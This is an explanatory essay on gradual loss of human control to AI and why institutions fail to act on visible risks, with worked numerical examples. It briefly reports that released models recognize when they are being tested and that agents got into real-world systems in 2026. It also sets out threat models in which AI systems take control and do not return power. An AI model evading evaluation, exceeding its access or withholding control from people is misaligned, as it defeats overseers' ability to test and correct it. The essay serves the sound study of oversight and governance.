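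An AI assistant that schedules votes can determine the result even when people cast every vote. Suppose five people have to choose between plans A, B and C by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. Two people rank the plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the assistant schedules B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it schedules A against B first, A wins and then loses to C.

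This only works when preferences form a loop like that one. The members could also vote on the schedule first, but they would have to know that it mattered. A rule that only people may vote gives little protection if nobody checks how the AI system chose or ordered the options.

### What the model can and cannot establish

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose it as a reference point for tracking how far a society is from irreversibly losing human agency.

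A single human dictator would also satisfy this condition. So would a committee that required unanimity for everything, since its only decisive coalition would be the whole committee. The condition therefore makes the most sense as a warning about concentrated power. To know whether humanity has lost its influence, we also need the composition metric, which shows whether people or AI systems hold that power.

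A formal end state also doesn't show that a society would be unable to leave it. Whoever appointed three AI systems to the example committee could remove them. Boudreaux gives three reasons why this might not happen in a whole society: AI systems would be in control and might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from all the institutions that had come to use it would be very costly and complicated. These reasons are plausible, but they are claims about politics and institutions that counting coalitions cannot test.

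The model is mathematical, so it does not measure how many real decisions have moved to AI or how fast they are moving. To use it, researchers would first have to identify who can settle a decision. A committee's written rules help with this, but markets and cultures have no such rules, and people can disagree about who decides anything in them.

A committee's formal membership can be a misleading guide to how much control people have. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, described in the previous section, people who consulted a chatbot usually followed its wrong answers. If one person on a committee of three people and two AIs always votes as the AIs recommend, AI effectively controls three of the five votes. But an AI that votes exactly as its human predecessor instructs has not taken over that person's decision.

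The count also gives every coalition equal weight, however likely it is to form. Three AI members that run on the same model would probably agree far more often than three people. Counting seats would then understate their power, and one fault in the model could affect all three votes.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out much of what drives social change. Jedlička focuses on two accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other a later version of Kasirzadeh's argument. Both rely on positive feedback, in which each loss of human control makes the next more likely. Jedlička thinks they neglect negative feedback, in which a loss provokes resistance that slows or reverses the trend.

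The paper describes several obstacles to a gradual loss of human control. People act on their interpretation of a new technology, whether or not it is accurate. A belief that AI will take everyone's job could start a political movement before many jobs have disappeared, and people who think AI is restricting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone. Countries also have different laws and political traditions, so AI may spread quickly in one and slowly in another, which makes it less likely that they would all lose control together.

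Jedlička expects conflicts between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. Past disputes over technology provide some support for this. English textile workers known as the Luddites destroyed machinery in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

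Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, possibly before the breakthrough happens. People who expect disempowerment could likewise act to prevent it, which would make their prediction wrong.

This is a fair criticism of any account in which the public stays passive. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution.

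Workers' leverage may also decline over time. The screenwriters could strike effectively because the studios needed scripts and had no adequate substitute for the people who wrote them. Employers would lose nothing if workers they didn't need went on strike. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work while institutions still depend on people.

One of Jedlička's own mechanisms also makes an irreversible loss of control more plausible. Societies can get locked into a technical or organizational choice, even a partly accidental one, because changing it later would be too expensive. Britain settled its dispute over railway gauges with an act of Parliament in 1846, and tracks, trains and stations then had to fit the standard. Early decisions about how AI agents take part in government or business could be just as hard to change.

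Jedlička concludes that a smooth decline is less likely than a future with many possible branches, some of which still lead to disempowerment. Jedlička gives no probabilities and accepts that people could lose control permanently, or that a long gradual decline could end in sudden unrest. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe is therefore best treated as one possible path, and its probability depends heavily on how people respond.

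### Slow adoption and other kinds of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control for more practical reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Factories got little benefit from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around it, and the effect took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics.

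They argue that early figures on AI use exaggerate its influence. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but most US employees still don't use AI daily. Safety concerns and regulation slow adoption further in areas where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every action. If a company requires approval for everything, they argue, either the reviewer tends to approve actions without properly checking them, or the company loses to a less safe competitor. They recommend instead audits, monitoring, limited permissions, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

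They think market forces should encourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. They acknowledge that markets worked less well for social media, where harms are harder to trace to a particular product.

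Waymo's success with driverless cars shows that customers and regulators can reward safety, but not that people will keep control of AI in general. An AI system can be safe, accurate and profitable while it takes over work that once gave people leverage. The robots in the hammer factory did this without making any mistakes.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that control without alignment is enough to manage the risk. Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI can become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent as usually described, and they doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform people who use AI tools.

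Slow adoption of AI would give institutions more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but it would not guarantee that the losses could be reversed. Influence that people lose over forty years could be harder to recover than influence they lose over four, because after forty years nobody of working age may remember doing the job without AI.

The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs separate analysis. This is a significant gap here, since Kulveit argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not predict what comes after the period they describe. They consider slow, systemic harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

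### Could owners and voters reverse course?

People will still own companies and vote in elections, at least at first. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks how shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians could all lose control. The commenter argues that if AI-run companies make huge profits, surely somebody gets rich and can decide how to spend the money. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a problem, but not really an existential threat by itself.

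This is a serious objection to the claim that *everyone* loses influence, but it is much less reassuring for most people, who own few shares. If a handful of owners kept control of the AI systems that ran the economy, most people would still have lost control, even though humanity as a whole had not lost it to AI. Under RAND's metrics, the decisive coalition would be very small and made up entirely of people.

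Owners may also find it hard to change course individually, even though they have the legal right to do so. The owner of the hammer factory could rehire the workers at any time, but would then lose customers to competitors that kept their robots.

Voters can solve this problem, because a law can bind every hammer company at once. Foreign competitors are harder to deal with, though a country can restrict their products or negotiate common rules. Voters would also need accurate information about what AI systems were doing, and officials who could still carry out their wishes. These conditions are easier to meet early on.

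In a separate comment on Mowshowitz's essay, a reader rejects the premise that disempowerment is necessarily bad. The reader argues that if a better and smarter system replaced human decision-making, people should judge that system by its properties and not by who holds power. Boudreaux takes the opposite view, describing agency as the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they value. Even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to preserve some human influence, because people may need it if the system stops producing good outcomes.

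### Evidence of a shift and evidence of permanence

Evidence that influence is shifting away from people would show that they make fewer decisions, or that their decisions have less effect. Some such evidence exists for particular activities, including results from the chatbot experiments and conversations described in the previous section. But it does not measure who belongs to decisive coalitions across a society.

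Evidence that these losses are permanent would have to come from attempts to reverse them. Researchers could look for organizations that tried to restore human decision-making and failed, or for recovery costs that keep rising the longer an organization uses AI. The sources discussed here contain no clear example of a large institution that tried to take decisions back from AI and could not.

Institutions have sometimes regained some control after a visible failure in one industry. Regulators revoked Cruise's license, and authorities introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. These cases are weaker evidence that institutions could reverse a slow loss of control across many industries, with no obvious failure to react to.

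The case for permanence therefore rests mainly on theory. A model summarized by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes one possible mechanism. When AI agents give people good information, people have less reason to learn for themselves. Individual learning adds to the knowledge everyone shares, so when people learn less, shared knowledge declines. In the model, moderately accurate AI can benefit society overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. Shared knowledge takes constant effort to maintain, which can create a tipping point.

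A model with a tipping point shows how a series of individually sensible choices could lead to a result that is hard to undo, without anyone planning it. It doesn't establish that such a tipping point exists in the world, but unlike a general warning about dependence, it suggests measuring whether people keep learning things that AI could tell them.

Present evidence suggests that some influence is shifting away from humans and that parts of this shift could become very hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that a society-wide loss of control would be irreversible, but waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of acting early, because the most convincing proof would be a failed attempt to recover control.

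### Keeping human decisions recoverable

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop "agency evaluations" alongside tests of AI capabilities and safety. These would examine whether a system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes which options people see. RAND is now developing a version that it calls agency audits. The same model could be harmless when it takes notes and have great influence when it prepares a committee's agenda, so an audit would have to examine both the model and how an organization uses it.

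They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation for high-stakes decisions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The exact minimum matters. If three of the five members in the example committee are human, they can decide by themselves only if they all agree, but if four are human, any three of them can. A committee could also require that any group that can pass a decision include at least one person, but a single compliant member could satisfy this rule.

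A minimum of this kind would also need to cover agenda-setting, for instance by giving people the right to see rejected options and add their own. The minimum would slow decisions, and organizations that complied could lose out to others that didn't, so it makes more sense as a sector-wide rule than as a voluntary policy. In the CBS News report, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell argues for "strategic friction", meaning that developers and companies deliberately keep people involved at set points in the work. This would slow the work at those points but leave the rest automated.

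The third recommendation is to track the composition of decisive coalitions over many years and across areas. Suppose 1,000 committees like the one in the example each replaced one person with AI. Every committee would still have a large human majority, and none would have much reason to raise the alarm. But each would have lost 60% of its all-human minimal coalitions, and if they all used the same AI model, one company's product would have a vote on every committee.

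Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI's authority covers one task or many. Override rates would be more informative alongside the planted errors discussed in the previous section.

Finally, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organization could restore human decision-making. Suppose a benefits agency has 100 caseworkers, each of whom can decide ten cases a day. The agency introduces AI and stops recruiting, and 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After seven years, about 48 are left. If the agency then had to turn the AI off, they could decide about 480 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day, even if their skills had not faded. If replacements took a year of 250 working days to train, the backlog would reach about 130,000 cases before the replacements could start.

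The law would still allow this agency to return to human decisions, so it would appear to be in full control. It would need a test to discover the shortage while there was still time to fix it. Every few months, its staff could decide a random sample of cases without AI and record how long they took and how many errors they made. The agency could use the results to work out how many people it needs to keep trained. It could also set a minimum standard, such as being able to handle all urgent cases without AI within two weeks, and stop automating further whenever a test shows it can't meet that standard.

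## Why do institutions fail to act on trends they can see?

By late 2026, AI risk was getting a lot of official attention. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, had called for stronger oversight in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in September. They wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold. The same day, President Donald Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

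On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

### The gap between attention and response

Two weeks before Guterres spoke, a group of governments and companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives its main terms:

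- Developers of advanced models promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate them, create ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
- Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Both will work on a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and better early warnings and incident reports. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

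These measures are sensible, and several would help with the trends described earlier. But Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* notes that the text is non-binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was fine but would never work without regulators to follow up.

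Many countries lack the means to follow up on a trend they can see. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a team led from Beijing and Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators as of August 31. The table shows how many countries had "relatively stable arrangements" on some of these indicators.

| Capability | Countries out of 24 |
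|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risk signals | 16 |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modeling | 11 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | 5 |

Two-thirds of the countries assessed can look for signs of danger, but only about a fifth have stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed. The assessment may miss confidential arrangements, and arrangements that are stable on paper may not work in practice. The sample includes 13 high-income countries, which scored higher overall, so the world is probably less prepared than these figures suggest.

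Companies' efforts are harder to measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on superintelligence alignment, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. One company's computing power in one week is not directly comparable with a research budget, but a third is more than five times 6%.

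Safety research has grown quickly, though from almost nothing. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, researchers had an AI model classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Only 53 of the 2,328 safety papers were mainly about monitoring. (Conference papers leave out a lot of safety work, which often appears in reports and preprints.)

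Governments have sometimes acted forcefully. In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and the government approved early customers one at a time. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim welcomed this but pointed out that officials had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. The officials were worried about hacking, which is probably the easiest of the five trends to picture. Governments have not intervened in a comparable way on slower dangers such as overreliance.

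### Discounting, scattered responsibility and concentrated interests

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who developed the idea of the predictable surprise, trace failures like this to cognitive, organizational and political causes.

One cognitive cause is discounting the future, which means giving a cost less weight the later it comes. Someone who discounts at 15% a year would pay at most about $6 billion today to prevent a certain loss of $100 billion in 20 years, but up to about $50 billion if the loss were five years away. Discounting can explain a lot of inaction on climate change but less on AI, where many warnings concern the next few years. However, a politician who faces an election in two years may care very little about anything after it.

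Bazerman also writes that people tend to believe things will turn out better than the evidence suggests ("positive illusions") and to respond weakly to dangers they have not experienced or cannot picture vividly. Both tendencies seem likely to matter for AI, since nobody has lived through the worst outcomes that experts warn about.

The organizational cause is that no single person or body has both all the relevant information and the duty to act on it. A developer knows how it trained a model, a hospital using the model sees its mistakes, and a regulator may see neither. Each can reasonably expect someone else to deal with the problem. Only about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had stable arrangements for deciding who is responsible for what. Even a single group can have this problem. PHP's security team needed consensus to fix a bug it had known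 about for two years.

Prevention can be politically difficult because its costs often fall on a few organizations while its benefits are spread over everyone. A rule that cost five companies $1 billion each and saved 300 million people $30 each would leave the country $4 billion better off. But each company could justify spending millions to defeat the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a $30 saving.

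The companies have a great deal at stake. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reports McKinsey's estimate of that year's investment in AI infrastructure and models. Safety work also competes with a developer's other uses for its chips. In Gan's economic model, a developer has to take extra computing power for safety from serving customers or from research on more capable models. In one scenario, this extra computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The 75% is an assumption. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In either case, the company's customers give up services for a benefit that goes to everybody.

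Some of the industry's money has gone into politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political fundraising group that set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million in initial funding from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, while groups that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. So concentrated interests do not always win. People who each have a small stake can organize once enough of them are worried, although they may do so too late to act on the trend.

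### How warning signs become normal

People can also investigate a warning sign carefully and still come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Over the next few years, engineers and managers came to accept damage that the design had ruled out:

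1. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring. They investigated, concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable.
2. Erosion returned on several flights in 1984. No joint had failed, so engineers came to expect some erosion.
3. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, they found soot behind a primary O-ring, which meant that gas had got past it. They relied on the second ring as a backup.
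4. A few months later they found a joint where gas had burned through the first ring and damaged the second. NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for every flight that followed.
5. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation.

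Vaughan argues that the managers followed the usual procedures and did not knowingly break safety rules to keep to a schedule. But those procedures let them compare each flight with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the risk had been 4% per flight, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely. The engineers also had useful data that they did not put together in time. The commission that investigated the disaster found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

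AI developers could fall into the same pattern. One possible example is that companies release models that recognize when they are being tested, which is now common. Each release may be a reasonable decision, but if nothing goes badly wrong, it becomes a precedent for the next one. The agents that got into real-world systems in 2026 are a less likely example so far, because governments reacted with alarm.

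A fixed limit, set before the results come in, makes this kind of drift easier to notice. Without a numerical limit, a developer may just compare each new model with the last one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

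### Why developers keep racing

A developer that sees the danger may still be afraid to slow down alone. The table below illustrates this with made-up payoffs for two developers, A and B. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

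A rule with penalties can change the outcome. If a regulator fined any developer that raced the equivalent of 2 points, a developer that raced would get at most 2 points when the other slowed down and −1 when it didn't. Slowing down would then be the better choice in both cases.

The real situation may be less bleak than the table. A developer that wins the race with an unsafe model could suffer from the resulting disaster too, so racing against a slower rival might be worth only 2 instead of 4. In that case, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. The problem is then mainly one of trust, and it gets harder with more developers. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will do so is only 41%.

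The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. The first group's public statements are consistent with preferring a joint slowdown to a race, though such statements are easy to make and Anthropic has already dropped one pledge to pause. The second group may not share that preference, because someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to want everyone to slow down.

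Governments can get into a similar race. Guterres warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A country that regulates strictly may fear losing investment or military advantage to one that doesn't. An international agreement could solve this, but each country would want to verify that the others were complying. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure large amounts of computing power, but have a harder time telling whether a developer is using it for safety or capabilities.

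### Harm that builds up over long use

Institutions can also miss a trend because of how they test for harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. The paper calls this "trajectory neglect".

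Their example is a person who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the person accepts. A tester who read only one reply would probably approve it.

Small effects can add up. If each conversation made someone 2% less likely to ask another person for advice, the likelihood would fall by 87% over 100 conversations. No test of a single answer could detect a 2% change in what a user does later.

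Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. It leaves no single event or dangerous answer to point to. Its cause is uncertain, because a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already lonely. It is also hard to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

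The paper makes an argument without presenting new data, and the studies it cites have mixed results. In one, using an overly agreeable AI for three weeks affected people's advice-seeking and their satisfaction with real-world social interactions. In another, a four-week randomized trial, the type of chatbot and the type of conversation did not significantly affect the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause.

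Li and colleagues' narrower claim, that finding no problems in a sample of answers does not show a system is safe for sustained use, is more secure. The evaluations planned under the Paris Call could miss problems that emerge with sustained use, since they focus on malicious use and loss of control. Longer studies cost money, may delay useful products and require access to private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore propose asking for more evidence about a personal adviser that people use every day than about a tool for a single task.

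### Do crises use up the capacity for prevention?

An institution that is dealing with one danger may have less capacity to deal with another. When an emergency comes, it moves money and experts to the response and delays prevention work. If this happens often enough, the people who understand long-term risks may leave, and the institution gets better at responding to crises but worse at preventing them.

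Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. It describes a future in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, helps governments allocate resources. The AGI systems amplify whatever attracts attention, and officials delegate more decisions to keep up. The central equation is:

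*C*<sub>next year</sub> = *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

*C* is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate. *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, which Sahoo sets at 8% a year. *α* is the loss in any year when people don't use that capacity, set at 9%. At some threshold, the loss becomes irreversible because rebuilding capacity would cost too much.

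In Sahoo's main result, institutions reach this threshold after 15–20 years, or 25–35 years with standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Sahoo based the parameters on studies of other subjects, including outsourcing and skill loss, and other plausible values give results anywhere from 8 to 50 years.

Where the threshold lies also matters. If people delegate half of all decisions and never use their capacity to contest them, they lose 13% of their remaining capacity each year. They would reach a threshold at a quarter of the original level after about ten years, and one at a tenth after about 17.

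Every choice of parameters in Sahoo's model leads to a threshold, which Sahoo finds reassuring. This result follows largely from the equation, which has no term for hiring, training or reform. Capacity can therefore never grow, so any steady loss must eventually cross whatever threshold the modeler has picked.

The historical check is also unreliable. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says the $150 billion was 86% of total federal spending. It would have been around 5%. The percentages may refer only to the categories Sahoo counted, but even then, a fall in spending would not show that crises caused it.

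The mechanism is plausible, and the antimicrobial resistance case gives it some support, since local leaders' attention faded each time they contained an outbreak. Sahoo's main remedy, a prevention budget that cannot be spent on emergencies, does not depend on the model's dates. The drawback is that money would stay in long-term programs even when it was needed for a crisis.

### When waiting is reasonable

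Inaction may sometimes be good judgment, though all of these explanations treat it as a failure. For example, a safeguard that costs $10 billion and would halve the damage from a $200 billion disaster is worth buying only if the disaster has more than a 10% chance of happening. An official who trusts a forecast of 2% will decline it, and one who trusts a forecast of 20% will buy it, even if neither is biased or captured by industry. They may never get the evidence to settle their disagreement unless the disaster happens.

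False alarms are another reason for caution. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Within a month, early fears about Mythos also looked exaggerated to some security specialists. An institution that reacted strongly to every warning would waste money and lose credibility it might need later.

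Early rules can do harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of deliberately pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They worry about rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage, slow the spread of useful AI, or concentrate power in a few companies.

But Fist and colleagues still think governments should prepare now. They recommend measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never materializes, such as giving governments more information about automated AI research and more ability to respond to it. They argue that without preparation, their preferred way of pacing AI would be impossible to implement later.

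This suggests that we can tell reasonable waiting from neglect by checking whether an institution is collecting information that could change its mind and taking precautions that have little downside under any forecast. Incident reporting seems to meet both criteria, yet only six of the 24 assessed countries have stable arrangements for it. Uncertainty about the forecasts can justify delaying strict limits, but it is a poor explanation for not recording incidents that have already happened.

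## When is there enough evidence to act?

Recording incidents is inexpensive, but an institution must eventually decide whether the evidence justifies an expensive or restrictive measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, calls this the evidence dilemma (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

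### Too early to know, too late to change

AI agents can improve much faster than legislatures pass laws. In the year before the report, the coding tasks they could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a human programmer's time to about 30. If task length kept tripling every year, it would grow 27-fold in the three years a law might take to pass. By December 2026, agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

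Some of the evidence that does exist never reaches policymakers, because developers keep much of it to themselves, as Bengio and colleagues note.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980. People can still change a technology early in its development, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as writing that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His version adds that late action works less well because companies, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology.

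Taken literally, the Collingridge dilemma means that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, replies that history refutes this, and looks at when the dilemma is mild. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. A dangerous technology may be confined to a few facilities with competent operators. Nuclear engineers, for example, can build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly how an accident would unfold. Research can also be easier to control than products. In the 1970s biologists paused early experiments on recombinant DNA, assessed the risks, and resumed with tighter laboratory safety. (Parson concedes that they may just have been lucky.)

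The dilemma is more severe when the harm depends on how people use a technology, or when the technology is too diffuse to define. Parson puts AI in the second group.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. That means keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on a few very large systems, and preferring technologies that still work tolerably if a decision about them turns out to be wrong. A hospital that can switch between AI suppliers, and whose staff can still do the work themselves, can cope with discovering a problem late, unlike one that has built everything around a single model.

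### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a trend will cause a loss of $1,000 million, and a safeguard costs $20 million. The safeguard prevents half of the loss if an institution adopts it now, but only a tenth if the institution waits until the danger is confirmed.

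- Acting now costs 20 for certain, plus a 10% chance of losing the other 500. The expected cost is 20 + 50 = 70.
- Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the institution pays 20 and still loses 900. The expected cost is 10% × 920 = 92.

Acting now is better, even though there is a 90% chance that the safeguard will be unnecessary. If *p* is the probability of the danger, the two options have the same expected cost when 20 + 500*p* = 920*p*, which gives *p* = 20/420, or about 4.8%. If the probability is higher than that, the institution should act now.

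The answer is sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Act now | Wait | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 92 | Act now |
| The danger has a 3% chance | 35 | 27.6 | Wait |
| Early action prevents only a tenth of the loss | 110 | 92 | Wait |
| Early action costs another 30 to undo if there is no danger | 97 | 92 | Wait |
| Late action prevents 40% of the loss | 70 | 62 | Wait |

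In this case, early action is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 28% of the loss, so a rule that nobody knows how to write well should probably wait. The cost of undoing a measure matters just as much. If that cost is 30, the break-even probability rises from 4.8% to about 11%. The evidence needed to act on a risk therefore depends on the measure. Weak evidence can justify one that is cheap and easy to reverse, but one that would be hard to remove needs stronger evidence.

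People also don't always have to agree on the probability to agree on acting. If one expert puts it at 6% and another at 40%, both should support the safeguard in the original example, because both estimates are above the break-even point.

A third option is to pay for better monitoring. Suppose this costs 5 and detects the danger early enough for the safeguard to prevent 40% of the loss. The expected cost would be 5 + 62 = 67, slightly better than acting now. But this assumes the evidence arrives in time. If the first clear confirmation is the disaster itself, waiting costs 100.

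### How far ahead of the danger to act

An institution that decides to wait for a sign needs to know how early the sign has to come. Suppose a measure of risk doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months to put in place. During those months the measure doubles *L*/*d* times. To have the response working before the measure reaches the danger level, the institution has to start when it is at 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup> of that level. For a response that takes 24 months:

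| Doubling time | Doublings before the response is ready | Latest point to start |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1/4 of the danger level |
| 6 months | 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 months | 6 | 1/64 |

At 1/64 of the danger level there may be no visible harm, so anyone who proposes to act will look alarmist. This is a numerical example of the evidence dilemma. The faster the trend, the less evidence there can be when institutions have to decide.

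A regulator that has already drafted the rules and hired the inspectors can respond faster, so it can wait for much better evidence before it acts. If a risk doubles every four months, a regulator that needs 24 months to respond has to start when the risk is at 1/64 of the danger level, while one that needs 12 months can wait until it reaches 1/8.

The rule leaves no margin for error. If test results are six months old when officials see them, those six months count toward *L*. Officials who underestimate the speed of a trend will start too late, like the ministry in the earlier cyber capabilities example. The rule also assumes steady growth toward a known danger level, but for most AI risks nobody knows that level.

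### Artificial canaries

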